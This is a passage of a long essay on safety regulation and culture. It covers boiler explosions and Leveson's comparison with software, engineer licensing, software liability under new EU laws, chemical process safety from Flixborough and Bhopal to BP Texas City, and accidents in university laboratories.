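The steamboat law did not cover American factory boilers, which continued to explode. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) reports that the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had the most explosions, with 47.

The Hartford company had the same idea as the Manchester insurers but more influence on how manufacturers built boilers. According to Hartford Steam Boiler's own history, its standards quickly became the usual specifications for design and maintenance. Insurers could also see the value of inspection in their accounts. The actuarial paper *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* reports that losses fell as a share of premiums when companies inspected the boilers they insured, and warns that a company that saved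 much on inspection risked paying far more in claims. This is testimony from the industry and not a controlled comparison, although an insurer that misjudged the value of inspection would have lost money.

In March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The explosion levelled the building, killed 58 people and injured 117, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Massachusetts adopted rules that limited boiler pressures and set requirements for parts such as rivets. ASME then wrote a boiler code, dated 1914, that other states could adopt. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, some manufacturers opposed limits on pressure, and railway managers wanted different inspection rules for locomotives. One Philadelphia boiler engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company.

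Engineers wrote the boiler code, and some of those who had to follow it disagreed with them, which fits the view that rules came first and attitudes followed. But ASME's members had been discussing uniform ways to test boilers since the 1880s, so some engineers plainly cared about the problem before the law made them, and the law made the others follow. ASME's history gives no death counts for the years after 1914, so it cannot show how many lives the code saved.

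### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson, who published a second version of her paper in 1994, wrote about boilers because computers were taking over the control of dangerous machinery and she thought their makers were repeating old mistakes. Engines had improved much faster than boilers, just as computer hardware had improved faster than methods of writing software. Engineers had fitted boilers with safety valves and with lead plugs that were supposed to melt before the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing because nobody properly understood what happened inside the boilers.

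Leveson's best software example is N-version programming, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. Engineers had borrowed the idea from hardware, where three copies of a part seldom wear out at the same moment. But software fails because somebody made a mistake in writing it, and different teams may make the same mistake. Leveson cites experiments, including some of her own, that cast doubt on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Even so, most computerised commercial aircraft systems of the time used the technique, and people cited it to justify claims of extremely high reliability.

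Leveson also compared two computer systems for shutting down nuclear reactors in an emergency. The Canadian one had about 6,000 lines of code, written as simply as possible, with hardware devices to catch some of its errors. The British one, for the Sizewell B reactor, had 100,000 lines and combined shutdown with ordinary control functions, though reactor designers normally keep the two separate. She thought the British system was too complex to check with the best available methods. She drew a similar lesson from the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose makers removed the usual hardware safety devices because they trusted the software, and put them back after a series of massive overdoses.

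Leveson saw another parallel between boilers and computers in who was blamed for accidents. After a boiler explosion, people usually accused the owner or operator, and rarely the engineer who had designed the engine. At a British chemical plant, a power failure caused the computer to print a long list of alarms. The designers had assumed the operator would immediately shut the plant down, but he stood watching the printer, wondering what to do. Such long lists overload people, and Leveson thought the designers should share the responsibility.

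The boiler comparison is more convincing about the danger of trusting a safety device that nobody understands than about what the law can do. The American steamboat law of 1852 worked partly because it came with a good test. An inspector could fill a boiler with water, raise the pressure and see whether it held, without knowing anything about the owner's attitude. No such test exists for a large program, and Leveson herself complained that software engineers had not validated most of their techniques.

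Leveson also wanted software engineers to set minimum levels of competence and safety themselves, and warned that if they did not, "the government will step in and do it for us". For most software, the government did not step in for about thirty years.

### Licences for engineers

Unlike product inspections, licences apply to individual engineers, who can lose them for signing off a dangerous design. American licensing began in Wyoming in response to inaccurate maps rather than a disaster. Anyone who wanted state water for irrigation had to submit a map of the streams, canals and reservoirs involved. When Clarence Johnston became state engineer in 1903, he found that lawyers, notaries and other untrained people were drawing these maps (McGuirt, 2007). Their errors made the water supply hard to manage.

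Johnston and his colleagues wrote a bill requiring engineers and surveyors to register, and the legislature passed it in 1907. He later reported a change "in the character of maps and plans", according to the ASCE Texas Section's *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*. His report is some evidence that licensing improved the work, though he was an official who had campaigned for the law.

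In August 1907, a few weeks after the first American engineer got a licence, the unfinished Quebec Bridge in Canada collapsed and killed 75 workers. The engineers had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating its weight. An inspector had reported that some of the steel was bending. On the day of the collapse the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, telegraphed from New York that nobody should add more load, but work on the bridge continued. Canadians often trace their strict licensing laws, which most provinces passed from 1920 onwards, to this disaster. Any licensing board would surely have passed Cooper, who was one of the most respected bridge engineers in North America, but a licence might have made it clearer who had the duty to stop work at the site.

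Texas came closest to the simple story of a disaster followed by a law. To save money, the school board in New London cancelled its gas contract in early 1937 and connected the school to a cheaper supply of waste gas from the oilfield. The American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *New London Texas School Explosion* describes how the gas pooled beneath the building and inside its walls. It exploded on 18 March, killing nearly 300 students and teachers. That year the state created what is now the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors and reserved the title "engineer" for people with a licence. Texas also required suppliers to add a smell to gas so that people would notice leaks. This requirement dealt with the hazard more directly than licensing did, because it works regardless of how good the engineers are.

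In 1965, at the urging of industry, the Texas legislature exempted employees of private companies from needing a licence. Until 1992, Texas engineers could also get a licence without an examination, based on their education and experience. Every US state had a licensing law by 1950, and *Professional Regulation*, a history by the National Society of Professional Engineers, puts the number of licensed engineers at more than 500,000. But that is only about 28% of American engineers. The people who design cars, phones and washing machines mostly work for companies under exemptions like the one in Texas. If they are more careful than programmers, fear of losing a licence cannot be the reason.

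The profession's ethics reflect licensing, but the change took a long time. The code that American electrical engineers adopted in 1912 made protecting the client's or employer's interests the engineer's first professional obligation. In 1974, the main joint body of American engineering societies finally adopted the rule that engineers must "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public. NSPE's code now begins with the same duty. This order fits the view that attitudes follow law, but the 1974 rule came 67 years after the Wyoming law, and much else changed in engineering in between.

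### The attempt to license software engineers

In 1998, Texas became the first US state to license software engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, opposed licensing the next year because it considered the idea premature and did not believe that licences would make software more reliable. Leveson had pointed out in her 1992 paper that nobody required software engineers on critical projects to hold anything like an engineer's licence. But in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), she and John Knight argued that the existing licensing system was the wrong remedy. The usual first examination tested general engineering subjects such as thermodynamics, which most programmers had never studied and would never use.

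The national body that sets engineering exams introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five years, and the body dropped it for lack of candidates after a final session in April 2019.

Hardly anyone needed the licence, so its low take-up does not prove that programmers do not care about safety. An employee of a software company could do the same job without it, and no customer insisted on it. American steamboat engineers got licences after 1852 because Congress required them, and a voluntary steamboat licence might have attracted few candidates too. The episode shows very little about what compulsory licensing would do for software. It does show that the software profession did not press for compulsory licensing, whereas many engineers had supported licensing laws to raise their standing with the public.

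### Who pays when software fails

Software companies have been unusually well protected from liability for their mistakes. A typical licence agreement provides the program "as is", disclaims all warranties and limits damages to what the customer paid. American courts have often enforced such terms between businesses. M. A. Mortenson, a construction company, submitted a bid about $1.95 million too low because of a fault in its bidding software. Timberline, the software's maker, already knew of the fault, but in 2000 the supreme court of Washington State held Mortenson to the licence agreement, which limited its claim to the price of the software.

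This protection has limits. Courts are much less willing to enforce such terms when a consumer is injured, and a passenger who never bought the software has not agreed to them. Makers of radiotherapy machines and aircraft have long been liable for defects in their products, whether in the hardware or the software. Aircraft makers also have to satisfy certifying authorities about their software. The protection is therefore greatest for ordinary software sold on its own, which is also where people most often accuse developers of carelessness.

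The European Union is bringing software clearly under product liability law. Its 1985 law applied to movable goods, and lawyers disagreed about whether that included downloaded programs. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 defines software as a product, including apps, operating systems and AI systems. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones.

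Under the revised directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, harm to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. It does not include purely financial loss, so the directive would not have helped Mortenson.

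Several provisions deal with problems that are particularly common with software:

- A company cannot use its licence terms to escape liability under the directive.
- A company may be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it controls the software's updates, including when it fails to supply an update needed for safety.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if it refuses.
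- If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its link to the harm once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

Companies can still escape liability in most cases if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for that product.

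The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law of 2024, works more like an inspection regime. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, except some products that have their own rules, such as medical devices and cars. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident affecting them. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and fuller information within 72 hours. The duty also covers products that were already on sale.

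Most of the act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks during design, ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They may check most products for compliance themselves, but the more critical kinds need an outside assessment. Fines for violating the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

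The two laws can reinforce each other. If claimants show that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm they suffered, a court will presume the product was defective. A manufacturer that neglects required security updates could then face action from both a regulator and injured customers. Inspectors on the rivers in 1838, by contrast, had no standard to apply, and victims were unlikely to be paid.

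### Compliance without care

Critics of regulation have long worried that people who have to follow rules will stop thinking about safety. British opponents of boiler inspection made this argument constantly, and one newspaper complained in 1879 that compulsory government inspection "would take the responsibility off everybody". The argument suited factory owners, but it has some merit. An organisation at the lowest of the IAEA's three stages, which sees safety only as an outside demand, may do only what an inspector checks.

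Leveson worried that the minimum set by a standard can become a maximum, because a manufacturer may feel no legal or moral duty to do more than the standard requires. She also worried that companies that stand to gain from a particular technique may dominate the drafting of a standard and weaken it. A standard can also shift responsibility from the developers, who control the product, to an agency that has much less control over it. She preferred flexible standards with general criteria, along with competent people who take personal responsibility for choosing the best method.

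The history of electricity illustrates another drawback. British electrical rules in the late nineteenth century required more insulation than was necessary, and critics blamed them for making installation expensive and slowing adoption. British electrical engineers replied that the rules reduced fires and injuries, and that accidents in the less regulated United States were so common as to be "part and parcel of the system". Both sides may have been right, in which case the rules prevented some fires and injuries but left Britain with worse lighting for years.

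Rules could still make boilers safer. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 are the best example of empty compliance, but Congress improved matters by giving their successors a real test to perform, a public salary and the power to stop a boat. A locked valve prevents tampering even if the engineer resents the lock. Such rules work best when the danger is familiar and an outsider can check the precaution. Software developers often face hazards that nobody has listed, and a risk assessment is much easier to fake than a pressure test, so the objection is stronger for software than it was for boilers.

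### What should happen to software now

If costs make companies more careful, those whose software is covered by the new European rules should start to behave differently from those that make similar software outside the rules. A company that sells a home-heating app in Europe would test it more thoroughly and keep better records, because the app could injure somebody or damage a house. A company whose accounting program can only lose its business customers money has less reason to change, at least until the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies. If both companies improve equally, something other than liability is probably responsible.

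Insurers should also want to know more about how their customers write software. Boiler insurers could reduce their losses because they sent engineers to inspect the boilers. An insurer that only sends a software company a questionnaire may learn little, and the company may take less care because the insurer will pay. Small developers could be a particular problem, since a firm with no assets or insurance has as little to fear from a lawsuit as the poorer steamboat owners had.

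The boiler record suggests that the reporting and security rules will have more effect than liability alone. The 1852 law had a visible effect within a year, while the liability provisions of 1838 produced few lawsuits and no measurable improvement. European claimants have better legal tools than the relatives of dead steamboat passengers did, but court cases take years. Reported incidents may well rise at first even if software is getting safer, because companies must now disclose problems they could previously keep quiet.

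On this view, attitudes should change last. This part has the least evidence, because nobody surveyed boiler-makers before and after the laws that governed them. Researchers could still survey software developers, asking them now and again in five or ten years whether they consider preventing harm to users part of their job. The most informative answers would come from developers who move from a product that the law covers to one that it does not, because only those who had come to believe in the precautions would keep taking them without the threat of penalties.

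## Chemistry: strong safety systems in industry, weaker ones in universities

Chemistry offers a rough version of that test, because most industrial chemists train in university laboratories before they work under a company's rules. The best evidence for a strong safety culture in chemistry comes from those companies. They have been learning from explosions for two centuries, and their engineers invented systematic ways to find hazards before anyone gets hurt. Since 1992, American law has required the more dangerous plants to use such methods.

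According to the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main US trade association, companies in its safety programme have averaged fewer than one recordable injury or illness a year per 100 employees for more than a decade, a lower rate than in shops or on farms. In 2024 these companies' safety record was more than four times better than the average for American manufacturing.

### From powder mills to federal law

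Explosives makers had to take safety seriously early because carelessness could kill them. E. I. du Pont, who founded the DuPont company in 1802 to make gunpowder in Delaware, built mills with three thick stone walls and a light fourth side facing the river, so that an explosion would blow out over the water. He lived close to the mills, and an explosion in 1818 killed more than 30 people and injured his wife. By company rule, nobody could enter a new or rebuilt mill until a senior manager had run it. In Britain, the Explosives Act of 1875 made similar precautions compulsory. It required factories to have licences, set minimum distances between buildings, and limited how much explosive and how many people each building could hold.

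Companies that did not think they were making explosives took longer to learn. At Oppau in Germany, BASF workers used small charges of dynamite to loosen a fertiliser containing ammonium nitrate when it set hard in storage. By one estimate they had done this 20,000 times without trouble. On 21 September 1921 a charge set off about a tenth of the 4,500 tonnes in the silo and killed more than 500 people. A recent change in the drying process had probably made some of the fertiliser easier to detonate. Manufacturers stopped blasting fertiliser loose, but this did not prevent explosions with other causes. In 1947 a fire on a ship at Texas City, Texas, set off a cargo of ammonium nitrate fertiliser and killed nearly 600 people.

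The 1974 accident at Flixborough in England changed how engineers treat alterations to a plant. Early that year, staff found a crack in one of six reactors that processed cyclohexane, a liquid about as flammable as petrol. They removed the reactor and connected its neighbours with a temporary pipe, which they had sketched in chalk on the workshop floor. The site had no qualified mechanical engineer, and nobody properly calculated the forces on the pipe. On Saturday 1 June the pipe gave way, and a cloud of vapour exploded and killed 28 people. The toll would have been far higher on a weekday. Engineers now review any alteration, however temporary, before making it, a practice they call management of change.

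Two years later a plant near Seveso in Italy released a cloud containing dioxin, and European governments responded with common rules for dangerous sites. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in *Linking OII and RMP*Info Data*, explain that the early rules mostly dealt with the technical side of each process. Serious accidents continued, and regulators came to think that bad management caused most of them.

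The worst accident happened in Bhopal, India, on the night of 2 December 1984. Water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid that Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary used to make pesticides. The two reacted and gave off heat, and gas spread over the city while people slept. The company had switched off the tank's refrigeration months earlier, and the equipment meant to neutralise or burn escaping gas was not working. The state government counted nearly 3,800 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher.

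After Bhopal, American chemical engineers set up a centre for process safety, and Congress made companies tell the public about the toxic chemicals they held and released. In 1989 an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. The next year Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules to prevent chemical disasters. It also created the Chemical Safety Board to investigate them.

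OSHA's process safety rule, issued in 1992, covers plants that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. A company must study what could go wrong with each process and repeat the study at least every five years. It must also write operating procedures, test its equipment and, as Flixborough showed was necessary, review changes before making them. If an incident could have caused a catastrophe but didn't, the company must start investigating within 48 hours. The EPA's 1996 rule is similar but concentrates on the danger to neighbours, so it also requires companies to work out their worst possible release.

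### What if the cooling water stops?

The best-known method for such a study is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which engineers at the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. A small team, including people who designed the plant and people who will run it, goes through the drawings one pipe or vessel at a time and agrees on what each is supposed to do. They then use guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to identify possible deviations, and ask how each could happen and what would follow.

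Suppose a plant makes a chemical in a stirred tank. Operators fill the tank with liquid A, and a pump slowly adds liquid B. The two react and give off heat. Water at 20°C flows through a jacket around the tank, and a thermometer in the tank controls the water valve to keep the mixture at 80°C.

The danger comes from a mismatch between heating and cooling. Many reactions go about twice as fast for every 10°C rise, so they give off heat about twice as fast too. The jacket removes heat only in proportion to the difference between the temperature of the mixture, T, and that of the water, W:

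heat removed per second = k × (T − W)

Here k depends on the size of the jacket and how well heat passes through it. At 80°C the difference is 60 degrees, and at 90°C it is 70. If the water valve is already fully open, this 10-degree rise increases the cooling by about 17% but roughly doubles the heat from the reaction. The mixture then heats up faster and faster, which engineers call a runaway, until the ingredients run out or the tank bursts.

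For the cooling water line, the team's notes might look like this:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Water pump stops, or valve sticks shut | Mixture overheats and may run away | Flow switch that stops the feed of B; backup pump on another power supply |
| Too little flow | Dirt partly blocks the filter | Temperature creeps up, especially in hot weather | Low-flow alarm; regular cleaning |
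| Too much flow | Valve sticks open | Mixture gets too cold, so B collects in the tank without reacting | Low-temperature switch that stops the feed of B |
| Reverse flow | Pump stops and water drains back out of the jacket | Jacket is partly empty when the pump restarts | Non-return valve; check on flow before adding more B |

Too much cooling lets unreacted B collect in the tank. If the tank later warms up, all of that B will react at once, perhaps faster than the jacket can remove the heat, and stopping the feed will no longer help. Somebody thinking only about overheating could easily miss this hazard, because too much cooling sounds harmless.

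The team then checks whether each safeguard would work when needed. If the high-temperature alarm and the water valve rely on the same thermometer, one fault could disable both. For example, if the thermometer sticks at 80°C while the tank is at 95°C, the valve won't adjust and the alarm won't sound. The team would ask for a second thermometer, wired separately to cut off B. It might also ask for a relief valve big enough for a runaway reaction, and a safe place for the contents to go. Another guide word, "as well as", covers things that should not be there, such as water leaking from the jacket into the tank. Unwanted water started the reaction at Bhopal.

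HAZOP studies are slow, and their quality depends on accurate drawings and on people who know how operators run the plant in practice. They also tend to produce long lists of safeguards that staff then have to maintain. The Bhopal plant had several safeguards on paper that were not working when the gas leaked.

### Removing the hazard

Trevor Kletz, ICI's safety adviser, thought engineers were too quick to add safeguards and should try to avoid the hazard instead. He gave a 1977 lecture titled "What you don't have, can't leak". Flixborough held so much cyclohexane partly because only about 6% of it reacted on each pass through the reactors, so the plant had to keep recirculating the rest. A more efficient reaction would have needed much less cyclohexane.

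Engineers call this approach inherently safer design. They can keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with something safer, use it in a milder form, or simplify the plant so that there are fewer ways to make a mistake. In the earlier example, they might replace the cooled tank with a narrow tube through which small amounts of A and B flow continuously. A cooling failure would then heat a few litres instead of several tonnes.

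In old nitroglycerine works, an operator watched the temperature of a vessel that held about a tonne, and sat on a one-legged stool so that he would fall over if he dozed off. In the 1950s, engineers introduced a reactor that mixed the ingredients much faster and needed to hold only about a kilogram, which made it much less important whether the operator stayed awake.

The Bhopal plant used methyl isocyanate only as an intermediate in making pesticide, so it did not have to store tonnes of it. After the disaster, DuPont changed one of its own processes to make the substance and use it up immediately. Such changes are easiest before a plant is built. They can also move the danger elsewhere, for instance when a factory that keeps less stock needs more deliveries by lorry.

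American regulators have gone back and forth on whether to require companies to consider safer designs. Under President Biden, the EPA told some plants to look for safer technologies and chemicals. Steelworkers protested in Washington in March 2026 against the agency's later plan to scrap these and other safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *‘Profits Over Safety’*.

### Did the industry's own programme work?

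Bhopal also damaged the industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made all its members adopt Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, process safety and emergencies. Companies set their own targets and reported on their own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled no members for failing to comply in the programme's first decade.

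King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's voluntary Responsible Care programme reduced pollution without penalties. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half, and members of the programme did get cleaner. But members started out dirtier than comparable non-members and improved no faster, and in some analyses they improved more slowly.

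The comparison would be unfair to the programme if the companies that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data up to 2001. They still found no improvement from joining, and some of their analyses suggested that members' air pollution per unit of output rose 7–9% relative to that of similar plants outside the programme.

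The programme's record looks better on accidents than on toxic emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. The estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants when they simply matched members with similar non-members.

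The larger figure is hard to believe. Slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* report about 1.6 accidents a year per 100 plants for members and 1.1 for non-members. If the programme had prevented 69% of accidents, members would have had about 4.3 without it, nearly four times the rate at other plants. Members tended to have more hazardous plants, but that is a very large gap, and the result only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. A modest benefit is more plausible. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest that managers can reduce accidents at little expense by giving them more attention, while cutting pollution often takes new equipment.

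From 2005 the association required outsiders to certify members' safety systems. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared members with other companies between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. Responsible Care did protect the industry's reputation. According to Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began.

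The evidence on the compulsory rules is not much clearer. Officials expected far fewer accidents after the rules of 1992 and 1996. Elliott and colleagues report that the early data did not show such a drop, although injuries from chemical accidents fell significantly between companies' first reports to the EPA and those of 2004–2005. Many safety specialists believe that the approach is sound and that companies have not really adopted it, which may be true but is hard to disprove.

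### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, BP's Texas City refinery had one of the worst American industrial accidents in decades, although it had safety rules and procedures and a very low injury rate. The Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) reconstructs what happened.

Operators were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, although the procedure required them to let some out. At 1:04 p.m. the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but the control room display showed about 8 feet and falling. A separate high-level alarm also failed. The liquid overflowed into a pipe that ran down the outside of the tower, and its weight forced open three safety valves. It then flowed into a drum with an open chimney and shot out of the top. The vapour spread to a pickup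 truck with its engine running, which probably ignited it. All 15 of the dead were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, some of which BP had put within 121 feet of the drum.

Hardly any of this should have been a surprise. Flammable material had escaped from the same chimney in eight serious incidents, and neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, had investigated them. In 1992 OSHA cited Amoco for a similar chimney that it considered unsafe, but withdrew the citation when Amoco argued that the design met industry standards. In 2002 BP engineers proposed connecting the chimney to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. Some operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 to 8, and BP had ordered budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another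 25% in 2005.

Staff at BP's refinery marked safety requirements as complete when nobody had met them, which is the empty compliance that critics of regulation warn about. OSHA did little to stop it. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that the agency had conducted only one planned process safety inspection of the refinery, in 1998, because it concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates.

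The injury rate misled BP as well. It mostly reflects falls, cuts and similar accidents, and BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury. Twenty-three people had died at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion, but the rate still looked excellent.

At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Nancy Leveson, who had compared software with steam boilers, was a member. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of the company's American refineries and found serious problems at every one. It concluded that BP had worked hard on personal safety but wrongly took falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was fine. The panel also warned that people "can forget to be afraid" during long periods without a disaster.

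The Board blamed cost-cutting more directly than the panel did. The panel said it lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety, though it found that the company had not always provided enough. The panel also found that each refinery had its own process safety culture. Staff at Cherry Point, in Washington State, trusted their managers and talked to them openly, but staff at Texas City, Toledo and Whiting did not. BP ran all five refineries under the same federal rules, so the differences must have had local causes.

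BP made a common mistake in treating a low injury rate as a sign that a disaster was unlikely. Elliott and colleagues compared injury records with reports of chemical accidents at 1,086 American plants between 1996 and 2000. Plants that had an accident causing death, major damage, evacuation or environmental harm had injury rates 24% lower than the others. This difference need not be causal, because plants also differ in the chemicals they hold. Poultry processors, for example, have many injuries but relatively small amounts of dangerous chemicals. After allowing for the chemicals on site, the study found no clear link in either direction. Only 53 of the plants had such an accident, so the study could have missed a weak link, but it does not support the idea that a low injury rate makes a disaster unlikely. The American Chemistry Council's impressive injury figures therefore cannot show that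 its members are good at preventing disasters.

### An investigator under threat

The Chemical Safety Board is one of chemistry's best safety institutions. It investigates why accidents happen, whereas OSHA and the EPA mainly check whether a company broke a rule. The Board has fewer than 50 staff and cannot fine anyone, but it has made more than 1,000 recommendations, and companies and regulators have adopted many of them (WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026)). By April 2025 it had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations on the Texas City refinery disaster, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

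President Trump has repeatedly proposed abolishing the Board, arguing that it duplicates the work of other agencies. Congress has refused each time, and in January 2026 it approved $14 million to fund the Board through September. On 26 May a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The Board was investigating when a House committee took up a plan to cut its budget by more than 40% (Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*). The committee then backed $14 million for the following year instead (KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026)). The Board was still active in November, when it repeated a warning about equipment for shutting off leaks remotely (Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026)).

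*Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*, a Bloomberg Government article, reports that the American Chemistry Council, an industry trade group, said it was lobbying the White House and Congress to save the Board, whose reports it called a valuable resource. The lobbying suggests that the industry cares about accidents, since the Board publishes detailed accounts of the industry's failures, though the Board may also be easy to support because it has no power to punish.

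### University laboratories

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was drawing up a liquid that catches fire in air. The plunger came out of her plastic syringe, and the liquid ignited and set her clothes alight. She died 18 days later. She had not been wearing a lab coat, and university inspectors had noted two months before the fire that people in the laboratory were not wearing them.

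Three years later, Los Angeles prosecutors brought felony charges against the university's governing board and Patrick Harran, the chemistry professor who ran the laboratory, for violating workplace safety law. Harran was apparently the first American professor to face such charges over a laboratory accident. Prosecutors dropped the case against the university in 2012, after it accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory, promised safety improvements and endowed a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name. In 2014 Harran agreed to pay $10,000 to a burns centre and do 800 hours of community service, without pleading guilty. The case depended on Sangji being an employee. Workplace law gives much less protection to students who are not on the payroll.

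The next serious accident to attract national attention happened at Texas Tech University in January 2010, and it led to the Chemical Safety Board's first investigation of a university laboratory. A graduate student was working on a government project to detect explosives. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, the two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams for each batch of explosive material, but had told only some students, in person, and relied on them to tell newcomers. None of the students the investigators interviewed knew of a strict limit. The student and a younger colleague wanted enough material for all their tests, so they decided to make about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. They did not ask the professors, and no rule required them to.

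They had found that small amounts did not explode when wet, and assumed the same was true of large amounts. The student put on goggles to break up some lumps and took them off when he finished. Then he went back to stir the material one more time, and it detonated. He lost three fingers and injured an eye. People in the laboratory told the Board that they each decided for themselves when to wear goggles.

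An industrial company with that much explosive would normally have had to write down the hazards and get approval for making a larger batch. Texas Tech had no such procedure. It had modelled its safety plan on OSHA's 1990 laboratory standard, which mainly covers poisoning and other health effects of chemicals, not explosions. The standard was voluntary for Texas Tech because federal workplace law did not cover employees of Texas's public universities. The Department of Homeland Security, which paid for the research, had set no safety conditions for this kind of work. The university had not always recorded or discussed earlier accidents.

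The Chemical Safety Board asked the American Chemical Society to write guidelines on evaluating hazards in research laboratories (*CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident*, 2011). By then, chemists in industry had been using hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) for about 40 years. Some experts also wanted tougher discipline in universities, although Johnson notes in *‘One major incident away’* that this may not be suitable for students.

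The National Academies' 2014 report on academic chemistry recommended that universities consider safety when they promote professors and set their pay, to change incentives that put funding and publications ahead of safety. It also recommended that universities collect reports of near misses so that other groups can learn from them. But universities still missed warnings. In 2016, a researcher at the University of Hawaii lost an arm when a tank of hydrogen and oxygen exploded. Shortly before, she had told her supervisor about a small explosion in a similar, smaller tank.

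Nobody has reliable accident rates for university laboratories. James Kaufman of the Laboratory Safety Institute, a training organisation, has estimated that accidents are 10 to 50 times more common in academic laboratories than in industrial ones. Such a wide range indicates how poor the data are. Scientists tend to call their laboratories safe despite frequent injuries, which suggests that many think there is little to report.

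### Same training, different employers

A chemist who moves from a university to a company like DuPont has the same training but works under closer supervision. Someone has to approve a larger batch, the chemist can be fired for refusing to wear goggles, and a manager will ask about recent near misses. If university chemists are more careless, their training in chemistry is therefore unlikely to be the main reason.

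Other explanations are possible. Cautious people may prefer industry. A factory runs the same process for years, so a long hazard study is worth doing, while a research student may do a different experiment every week. Companies also have more money and more permanent staff. A laboratory fire is unlikely to kill hundreds of neighbours, so a university can reasonably spend less on preventing one. But none of these differences explains why the Texas Tech students did not know about the 100-milligram limit, which someone could have written on the wall at no cost.

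University chemists can also change their safety habits without leaving the university, as most of those at Susan Silbey's "Eastern" university did under pressure from federal inspectors. The University of Minnesota tried a gentler method. In 2012 its chemistry and chemical engineering departments began working with Dow, a large chemical company, and graduate students and postdoctoral researchers formed a safety team with members from each research group. Team members visited Dow's laboratories and began inspecting one another's. The professors, experiments and chemistry courses stayed much the same. It is hard to tell whether the team prevented any accidents, because serious accidents are too rare in two departments for a few years of records to show a difference.

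## Biotechnology: containment rules since Asilomar and where they failed

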